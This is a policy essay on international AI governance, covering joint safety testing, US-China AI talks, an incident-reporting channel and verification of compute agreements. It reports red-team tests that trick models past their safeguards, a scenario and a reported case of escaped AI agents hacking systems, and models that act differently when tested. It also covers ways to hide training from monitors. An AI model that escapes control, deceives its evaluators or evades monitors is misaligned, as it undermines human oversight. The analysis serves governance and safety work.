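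The study also concludes that APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20 reach the same "safety outcome" through different approaches to bias. APEC suggests testing rules in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials. ASEAN recommends safeguards when companies deploy a system, the African Union promises to close social gaps, and the G20 wants more representative training data. But the study measures wording and has no data on outcomes. It also describes ASEAN's measures as voluntary in one place and mandatory in another.

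*Beyond the AI arms race* (2026), a follow-up essay by the study's lead author, makes a similar claim about transparency. It argues that human oversight in APEC, disclosure in ASEAN, cultural fit in the African Union and common principles in the G20 all let people examine, contest and correct AI decisions. Disclosure alone doesn't let people do all three, because an applicant who learns that software rejected her still needs someone who can look at the decision and change it.

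The clearest disagreement in the documents is over data governance. The African Union and ASEAN want more national or regional control over data, while APEC and the G20 want data to cross borders freely. Turobov and colleagues accept that no single framework could combine these positions, but still call them functionally equivalent because each solves its own members' problem. This stretches the term too far, because if two rules solve different problems, neither government has a reason to accept the other's rule as a substitute.

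The groupings share members, which weakens the essay's further argument that their agreement will last because they reached it independently. Seven ASEAN members and nine G20 countries, including China and the United States, also belong to APEC, and the African Union joined the G20 in 2023. Some of the similar wording may come from the same governments repeating themselves.

The study's better argument for functional equivalence concerns informal work. ASEAN estimates that very small businesses provide work for about 117 million people, more than formal companies employ. A law designed for large employers with legal departments would not cover most of these people. If a payment app determines whether a street trader can borrow money, a check built into the app might protect her better than such a law. Copying another country's law can therefore give people less protection than writing a different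 one.

Turobov and colleagues also argue that training can work better than penalties, because a government can't carry out complex safety checks without qualified staff. That is a good reason to train regulators, but it doesn't explain what a regulator should do about a company that understands the rules and ignores them.

### Standards written with China

SC 42, the main international committee for AI standards, held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, and an American organisation runs its secretariat. It belongs to ISO and the IEC, which write standards for products ranging from screws to medical devices. China, the United States and many European countries take part, and each country's national standards body has one vote. A final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

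The committee has produced standards on AI vocabulary, risk management and bias. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in 2023 and sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, including who is responsible, how to assess risks and what to do when something goes wrong. Independent auditors can certify companies in any country, so the German employer could understand a certificate from Singapore or Shanghai.

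A certificate for how a company manages AI doesn't show that a particular hiring tool is fair. The EU has commissioned separate European standards for its AI Act, partly because international standards tend to focus on risks to the organisation, while the law is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. Common standards can save regulators some work, but each regulator still has to decide whether the product is safe enough.

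Kerry and colleagues want governments, companies and campaigners from poorer countries to have better access to standards bodies. Large companies can pay engineers to attend years of technical meetings, but a small government may have nobody to send, so its formal right to vote gives it much less influence.

### The Hiroshima process

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 while chairing the G7. Callegari and Alaamer, in *Diverging paths to AI governance*, describe its three parts: a set of principles, a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and a voluntary reporting scheme. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs the scheme. Organisations all answer the same questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their reports.

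The first round, which began in February 2025, produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD has since opened the scheme to more kinds of organisation. Its launch list for the second version includes the AI developers OpenAI and Mistral AI, which is French, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and the online clothes shop Zalando. Organisations had to report by 1 September 2026 to be part of the next review.

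A common set of questions makes it easier to see which checks a company claims to carry out. But companies write the reports themselves, and the scheme does not require outside auditors to confirm them. Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, recommended making the reports easier to compare and separating what companies have done from what they intend to do. Without those changes, a regulator could use the reports to decide what to ask a company, but not to conclude that its product is safe.

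Countries that support the process can join its Friends Group, which had 66 members by March 2026, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026). Thirty-eight organisations had also joined as partners. The group's 2026 action plan is voluntary and includes workshops on the OECD's AI principles and the reporting scheme. Joining doesn't oblige a government to accept another member's safeguards. China is not in the G7 and was not among the Friends Group's 49 founding members in 2024.

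### Testing the same models together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes that test AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name about a year later. The network does not include China. Its ten members, listed in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

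Members have published three joint exercises. After a pilot in 2024, they ran a second exercise to test whether the safeguards on two open-weight models worked equally well in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes adapted 699 English prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and native speakers checked the answers. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

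Vij and colleagues found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against attempts to trick the model. In languages including Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes warned the user and then gave harmful instructions anyway. Literal translations made poor tests because prompts needed to fit the local culture. A government that accepts an English-language test from abroad could therefore miss problems that its own citizens will encounter.

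The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which can use tools to carry out tasks. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the safety pass rate in English was only about 40%, and the best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The tested models are now out of date, so the problems with the tests matter more than the scores. The institutes used other AI models as judges, which disagreed with human reviewers in 23–28% of cases and were too lenient in most languages.

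The other part, on cybersecurity, found that small testing choices can affect results. One model became less accurate when testers raised a setting that makes its answers more random, while the other hardly changed. Both ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low. Two honest laboratories could therefore easily get different results for the same model. The network finished its first best-practice guide in July 2026 to make such tests more comparable.

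Taking part in a test is also different from being able to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared what each institute did in the three exercises. In all three, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but the published reports don't record it running a model in any of the three. They don't record Canada running one either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the difference. The reports don't show whether either country wanted to do more.

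The automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute had Kiswahili speakers who could spot the mistakes, but it didn't control the scoring. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and letting each lead part of an exercise. This would also make it easier for countries to accept one another's results, because their institutes could repeat the tests themselves.

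The exercises have improved testing methods, but they don't commit any member to accept another's result. The American institute, which is part of the standards agency NIST, also said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026).

### Surveillance and censorship

Callegari and Alaamer argue that governments share the goal of trustworthy AI but pursue it in different ways. Critics can reply that governments don't share this goal, because they mean different things by words such as "safe" and "trustworthy". The Cambridge study can't resolve this disagreement, because the 40 themes it charts don't include surveillance, censorship or human rights.

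China's technical requirements for chatbots, issued in 2024, support the critics' point. They list 31 risks that developers must deal with. Several involve discrimination, but the first group is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the government. Developers must write at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A British laboratory might use much the same method to check that a chatbot won't explain how to launder money. The Chinese developer and the British laboratory could both call their results safety scores, although the Chinese score would partly measure censorship.

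The critics are therefore right that governments shouldn't accept each other's overall safety scores. But naming each harm separately shows where they disagree. A European regulator could consider a Chinese developer's results on discrimination and ignore those on political speech. It would need the results for each risk and some of the test questions, which the developer or the Chinese government might not want to share.

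Surveillance is harder to deal with because the government may be the danger. A law that keeps data inside a country can protect people from foreign companies but also make it easier for their own government to read the data. Democracies have this problem too. The EU's highest court struck down data-sharing arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies could obtain Europeans' data without strong enough limits. The German employer would have to ask whether the software was biased and also who could demand its applicants' data from the Singaporean company.

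Governments are more likely to accept one another's safeguards against failures that none of them wants, such as an AI agent leaking a customer's bank details. Common technical standards don't resolve differences between their laws. For example, Chinese companies have proposed standards for facial recognition at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Such standards can make cameras from different companies work together, but they don't determine whom the police may watch.

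## What can the United States and China do together while they compete?

The United States and China can warn each other about AI accidents and share some safety research without helping each other build stronger models. In 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they have not published rules for using it. An American official also said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military action, though China's accounts of their meeting don't mention this.

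### What each government says they agreed

Each government usually publishes its own account of a summit, so the wording can differ.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Written summaries from both |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "super intelligence" dialogue, meeting next by November, and an incident channel | An AI dialogue, meeting next in November, and an incident channel | Written summaries from both |
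| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in major military action | AI should always remain under human control | A US official's television interview and a Chinese written summary |

The Lima statement was the clearest result of the Biden administration's contacts with China on AI, which included a meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024. But it covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could still rely on AI to interpret radar warnings and recommend a response, and might have little choice but to trust it if there were only minutes to decide.

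President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and President Xi agreed to start intergovernmental talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Both governments also adopted the phrase "strategic stability". Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, argues that they meant different things by it, because Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine.

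The United States and China had different worries about AI. Shortly before the summit, Anthropic had given a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Lizzi Lee writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected hype or an excuse to restrict their access, then began to fear that American companies would keep such tools to themselves and leave Chinese networks exposed. Washington was more worried about theft. The White House accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

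The first US-China AI talks under Trump took place in September 2026, alongside trade negotiations and a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026) called them candid and constructive. The two governments' written versions of the visit's results, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House said that both sides would call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's version still calls it AI.

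The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though China's one-page statement gave few details (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

China previously favoured a broader approach to AI governance, with ethical rules and a large role for the UN. On 28 September a reporter asked its foreign ministry whether a narrow arrangement on safety and warnings meant that China had accepted the American approach. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should still be the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)).

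### Human control of military AI

The Shenzhen understanding is much less certain than the September agreement. The account of it comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who spoke on CNBC the day after Trump and Xi met on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. But he also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which is a much weaker rule.

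A rule requiring human approval for every military decision would be a big change. Some warships can already fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A rule covering only major operations would be easier to accept, but the two governments would have to agree on what counts as major. For example, a government that used a swarm of drones to sink a patrol boat might consider the attack minor.

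*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a fuller Chinese account, adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with energy and farm products, as an area for more cooperation. Neither account mentions a military agreement. Xi may well have agreed with what Bessent described, but China has made no written promise that other governments could hold it to. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

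It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and Trump and Xi discussed AI there, but the Chinese accounts of their meeting don't describe it as a round of the dialogue. Five days after the meeting, the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still referred to the next round as scheduled for November.

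### What an incident channel needs

In a speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He hoped the wider dialogue would prevent misunderstandings. But a week later there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

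The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a useful precedent. Governments negotiated it after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and both China and the United States later joined. It covers accidents that could send dangerous radiation into another country. A government must give notice "forthwith" through a named contact, and can mark some of the information as confidential.

For AI, the first problem is defining an incident. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that negotiators wanted to discuss what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. A workable definition could borrow the nuclear convention's cross-border test and cover cases where an AI system escapes its developer's control, or criminals use one, if the system could do serious damage in the other country.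 It should leave out political speech, which Chinese rules treat as a safety matter, because otherwise Beijing could use the channel to complain about what American chatbots say.

Setting the threshold takes judgement, because officials will stop reading alerts carefully if it is too low and won't learn from near misses if it is too high. The Chinese article argues that without reports there will be no collection of cases to show how the risks are changing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, suggests starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss a few incidents that are already public (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents in July 2026 would be an obvious first case.

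The contacts must be able to reach an AI company's engineers at any hour and have permission to talk to the other side. Bessent negotiated the channel, but the Treasury isn't an obvious place to run it. China's officials would also have to be free to answer, because a hotline is no use if Beijing decides not to pick up. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, even though a hotline existed.

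A first warning should go out within hours, even if the facts are incomplete, with a fuller report some days later. Governments will be reluctant to warn each other so early unless they can keep some things secret. They could agree in advance on what a warning must include, such as the systems at risk and the signs of an attack, and what it can leave out, such as a model's parameters or how its developer trained it. They could also promise not to publish a warning or use it as grounds for sanctions. Otherwise, the company at fault would have good reason to tell its government as late as possible.

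### A hypothetical incident

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for security flaws, and its engineers discover that the agent has escaped from the test environment. It is running on rented servers in three countries and trying to break into the computers of a port in eastern China. The company shuts down what it can and calls the US government.

At 11 a.m. the American duty officer sends a warning with the addresses of the servers, the kind of traffic the agent produces and a statement that nobody ordered the attack. It is the middle of the night in Beijing, so the channel only works if someone is on duty there. The Chinese officer confirms receipt, asks the port to block the servers, and sends back the addresses of two more that the Americans had not found. Both sides have received useful information, and the American company has revealed very little about its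 model.

The next step is harder because the agent got into the port through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. The port can't protect itself unless the Americans describe the flaw, but if they do, Chinese hackers could use it against American ports before the maker fixes it. One compromise would be to tell the maker immediately, give China enough information to block the attack, and describe the flaw to both governments when a fix is ready. The two sides should agree on that procedure in advance.

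China might also doubt that the attack was an accident, since American agencies do spy on Chinese networks and a runaway AI agent would make a good excuse. The channel can't prove the Americans are telling the truth, but a warning that arrives before China has noticed the attack is more believable than an explanation afterwards. It also gives Chinese officials another explanation to consider before they retaliate.

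The channel would help less if the agent ran on an open-weight model that criminals had downloaded. The developer couldn't see what they were doing or shut the model down, so both governments might have nothing to report until a victim noticed.

### Which safety research can rivals share?

In the 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union about the coded locks they were putting on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use. The idea made accidental war less likely without making Soviet bombs more powerful. AI safety research is harder to separate from the rest of the technology. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety work, but it also made chatbots far more useful and helped create the market for them.

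Ben Bucknall and colleagues tackled this problem in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They ask whether a joint project could:

- advance dangerous AI capabilities in general,
- help the rival's capabilities in particular,
- expose sensitive information, or
- give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a weakness in shared software.

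They apply these criteria to four areas: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They conclude that verification research and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Verification means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. Rivals have a reason to develop verification tools together because neither would trust a tool that the other had built alone. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how to report an incident, and can be useful without revealing much about anyone's models.

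Infrastructure and evaluations carry more obvious risks. Shared computers or software could give a spy a way in. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may reveal which steps are difficult, while the result tells a rival how capable the model is. The risks also vary a lot within each area, as these examples, which are not from the paper, suggest:

| Project | Main danger | What rivals could probably share |
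|---|---|---|
| A form for reporting incidents | Very little | All of it |
| Ways to tell whether a model knows it is being tested | Developers could train models to beat them | Most methods and general results |
| Secure environments for testing agents | A rival learns where to look for gaps | Design principles, but not details of a working system |
| Tests for help with biological weapons | The questions contain dangerous knowledge | How to run and score a test, but not the questions |
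| Training that makes models follow instructions | It also makes them more capable | Little beyond published research |

This matters for the official talks, because Bessent expects the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They could safely compare when a developer should test a model, who should see the results and what should happen if the model fails, but exchanging the most sensitive tests would be much riskier.

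Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Brookings event that technical exchanges could improve safety without requiring either country to accept binding limits. His examples were testing for loss of control, dealing with models that behave differently when they detect a test, and building environments that can contain them. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, preferred to start with standards and guidelines. He thought arms control was the wrong approach at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate limits. Both proposals fit the criteria of Bucknall and colleagues fairly well.

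### Unofficial scientific dialogues

Scientists from the two countries have agreed on more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in 2023, bring together senior researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist who, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines. They said that no AI system should:

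- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help,
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence,
- substantially help someone design weapons of mass destruction,
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to cross the other lines.

Participants at a meeting in Venice that September recommended that governments prepare jointly for AI emergencies and fund research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked governments to make developers show that their most powerful models were safe before deploying them. The Caixin article similarly argues that the official talks should next cover what developers must do before release, because an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong.

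The Singapore Consensus is largely a research plan. It came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from leading American companies and Chinese universities. It sets priorities for assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling them after deployment. It also identifies work that competitors could do together because it gives nobody much of an advantage, and compares this to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information while competing for customers.

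These meetings show that Chinese and American experts can describe the dangers in the same terms, which the governments will need to do when they define an incident. But most participants already took the dangers seriously, and they couldn't commit their governments or employers to anything. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face more than two years after the Beijing meeting proposed its limit on cyberattacks. Chan thinks official talks matter because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top" before they can engage properly. Unofficial dialogues are probably most useful for preparing ideas that officials can use once they have that permission.

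### Do the talks help a rival?

Some critics say the talks give whichever country is behind time to catch up. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% on benchmarks, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily. If talks persuaded Washington to hold its companies back, China might use the delay to overtake them. Some Chinese commentators suspect the opposite. They said in July that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage, Asia Times reported.

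The talks have not slowed either country so far. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had moved to tighten chip controls on China. The criticism would be stronger if Washington began to drop such controls to keep the talks going.

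Some companies have slowed down on their own. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026 but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A company with that worry is unlikely to go slowly for long unless its rivals do too. Talks between the two governments could lead to a joint slowdown, though each side would need a way to check that the other was taking part.

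Critics also say that talks make an untrustworthy government look responsible. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. That is a good reason to be wary of the Shenzhen understanding, because no outsider can see how much a Chinese or American commander relies on AI. The objection is weaker for an incident channel, because China can look for a runaway agent on its own networks after an American warning and loses little if the warning is false.

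The case for the talks is that some dangers threaten both countries. Analysts told ABC News that these could range from terrorists using AI to human extinction, though they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". These dangers give both governments a good reason to exchange warnings and some research, but may not be enough for either to accept limits on its best models.

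The United States has given up almost nothing for the channel, so it would lose little if China never used it. The greater risk is that both governments will treat the announcement as an achievement and leave the details unfinished. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could name the people who will staff the channel and agree on a first definition of an incident without slowing any of their AI projects.

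## How could governments that distrust each other check an AI agreement?

Governments could already count most AI chips and find the largest data centres. They can't yet reliably check what a rival's chips are computing, and a well-hidden site with thousands of chips might go undetected. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but probably could after five years of serious effort. It found much weaker prospects for verifying rules on AI in weapons, so the Shenzhen understanding on military AI may be harder to check.

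A limit on AI development is harder to check from home than a warning sent through the US-China incident channel, because the evidence is inside the other country. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could still work without trust if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

Suppose two governments agreed that developers must declare every training run that uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. EU law uses the same figure to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Each government would need to know whether the declared runs were what the developers claimed, and whether anyone was hiding other runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends several largely independent checks, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others.

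### Chip records

A registry would list each AI chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would update it whenever they sold or moved a chip. Inspectors could then look for missing chips. Governments could follow new chips from the factory onwards because very few companies make the essential parts.

Existing records show who owns most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

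A chip registry reveals how much compute each company has and, if it includes the armed forces, the locations of military chips that an enemy could target. It can fail if smugglers move chips or owners report false locations. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore check buyers' identities and verify where chips are after the sale. Governments could start registering new chips now, but for older ones they would have to rely partly on the owners' honesty.

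### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count its chips and compare the serial numbers with the registry. They can also install cameras to check that nobody adds or swaps chips after they leave, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests. None of this shows what the chips are doing, since a rack looks much the same whether it is training a model or running one for customers.

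A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require round-the-clock monitoring. If inspectors couldn't establish that chips were being used within the rules, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The draft compares this to American meat inspection, where a slaughterhouse can't operate without inspectors on site.

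On-site inspections are the most familiar check, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has conducted them for decades. But inspections expose a building's layout and security. Harack and colleagues point out that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his regime protected itself. An AI company would worry about revealing its trade secrets, and an army would worry about revealing almost anything.

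### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for such a small building. Smaller sites are harder to identify, because a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

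Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. They caution that their limit of about 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily day and night. The inspector would also need the local power company's cooperation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no published study had measured how often power monitoring misidentifies other activity as AI training. Both methods are ready to use for finding large sites, but they reveal little about a developer's work because they don't show what a site is computing.

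### Devices on chips and networks

Inspectors need instruments to learn what chips are doing. Some of Nvidia's chips, including the H100, already have a feature called confidential computing, which hides data from the computer's owner and can produce a signed record of the program that ran. In theory, this could let an inspector learn a lot about what the chips are doing while exposing very little confidential information.

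Each government would find it difficult to trust the other country's chips. China would have to believe that Nvidia had not hidden a back door in its chips, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Adding new features would also take years, because companies would have to design new chips and gradually replace the old ones.

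Network taps avoid some of these problems. They sit on the cables between chips and record the traffic, or just a digital fingerprint of it. The two governments could build them together from older, simpler components that both could examine. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that operators could add them to existing data centres. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip might take only months to develop, but say the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale are unclear. A tap would miss traffic on a secret extra cable, so inspectors would still have to check the wiring.

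Power sensors are the newest option. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power use of a single Nvidia H200 chip and used it to tell training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for models their detector had not seen before. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. In three of the four cases, a detector trained on the other disguises caught at least 99% of the training.

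That is impressive progress, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) also tested a detector against operators who tried to evade it. But one chip in a laboratory is much easier to monitor than a working data centre. The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful, because modern training includes reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of inference. An operator could use most of a secret project's chips for inference, which would look like serving customers, and update the model on only a few.

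### Re-running part of a declared run

Repeating a whole training run would be far too expensive, but inspectors could repeat a sample of it:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, and of the data and code in between. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if the developer changed them later.
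2. Afterwards, the inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust starts from the saved copy, repeats the training in that interval, and checks whether the result matches the next copy.

If a training run has 10,000 intervals of equal length, repeating 300 of them takes 3% of the original computing. This check can reveal that a developer lied about its data, its method or the size of the run. Power meters can then help show whether the declared work accounts for everything the data centre did.

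A computer that repeats a training run to check it needs the real model and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the American research institute MIRI, describes a design that would repeat the training in facilities with no outside connection. The design combines re-running with network taps and does not need chips that both sides trust.

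Two technical problems remain. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest repeat of a computation may not match the original exactly, and a cheat could exploit whatever margin inspectors allow. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might design data or code specifically to pass the test. As of 2026, the method is promising for trials, but governments can't yet rely on it.

### Whistleblowers

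An employee can reveal things that no instrument is set up to detect, including a secret site. Governments could give staff a confidential way to report violations to inspectors, protect them from punishment, and perhaps offer them money and a home abroad. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but not certain to work, because success depends heavily on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

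If each person involved had a 2% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 100 staff would have an 87% chance of exposure that year. With ten staff, the chance would be 18%. A government would choose loyal people and might threaten their families, so the real chances could be much lower. As AI does more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, which makes whistleblowing a weaker check.

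Reports from employees can be narrow enough to protect most secrets, but a disgruntled one could lie or reveal too much. Inspectors would need other evidence before accusing a government.

### Sampling, and how hidden chips defeat it

Inspectors can check a data centre by testing a random sample of its chips. If 1% of the chips are used for an undeclared run, each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of not being one of them. Inspectors who test 300 chips therefore have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one that is. Testing 300 works about as well in a data centre with a million chips as in one with 100,000.

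| Share of chips serving the undeclared run | Chance that 300 tests find one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

This assumes that the test makes no mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 3% of the chips that weren't used in the secret run, the inspectors would expect about nine false alarms and three real discoveries, and would need a different test to tell them apart. The operator could also pause the secret run when the inspectors arrived, so the inspectors would have to test continuous records that nobody could alter afterwards.

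The bigger problem is that inspectors can test only the chips they know about. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a secret run. Three hundred tests will probably expose it. If the country instead puts 1,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse, even testing all 100,000 declared chips would not expose the run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a way to record a data centre's traffic, explicitly excludes undeclared computers.

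The IAEA was regularly inspecting the nuclear material that Iraq had declared while the government ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency's members responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to some undeclared places.

The danger from hidden chips depends on how much computing they can do. The next table assumes that each H100 runs at 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers. The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten.

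| Hidden H100s | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^27 operations | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 months | 80 years | Poor |
| 10,000 | 1 month | 8 years | Good, unless the owner conceals it |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 10 months | Good, though concealment is possible |

A duty to declare training runs above 10^25 operations would be hard to enforce against a determined government. A limit of 10^27 would be much easier to enforce, because a government that cheated would need a site large enough to attract attention. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban runs above 10^27. The draft treaty would ban runs above 10^24 and monitor clusters as small as the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, or two ordinary AI servers.

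A high limit won't stay safe forever, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. They may also learn to spread a run efficiently across many small sites, as Harack and colleagues assume. An agreement would be easiest to check if governments registered chips before these changes, leaving few unregistered chips to hide.

### Secrecy

Governments have rejected verification before because it would reveal too much. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons has no inspection system, partly because inspectors might have learned the trade secrets of ordinary biotechnology companies. Harack and colleagues add that the great powers also thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. They would probably worry more about secret violations involving advanced AI.

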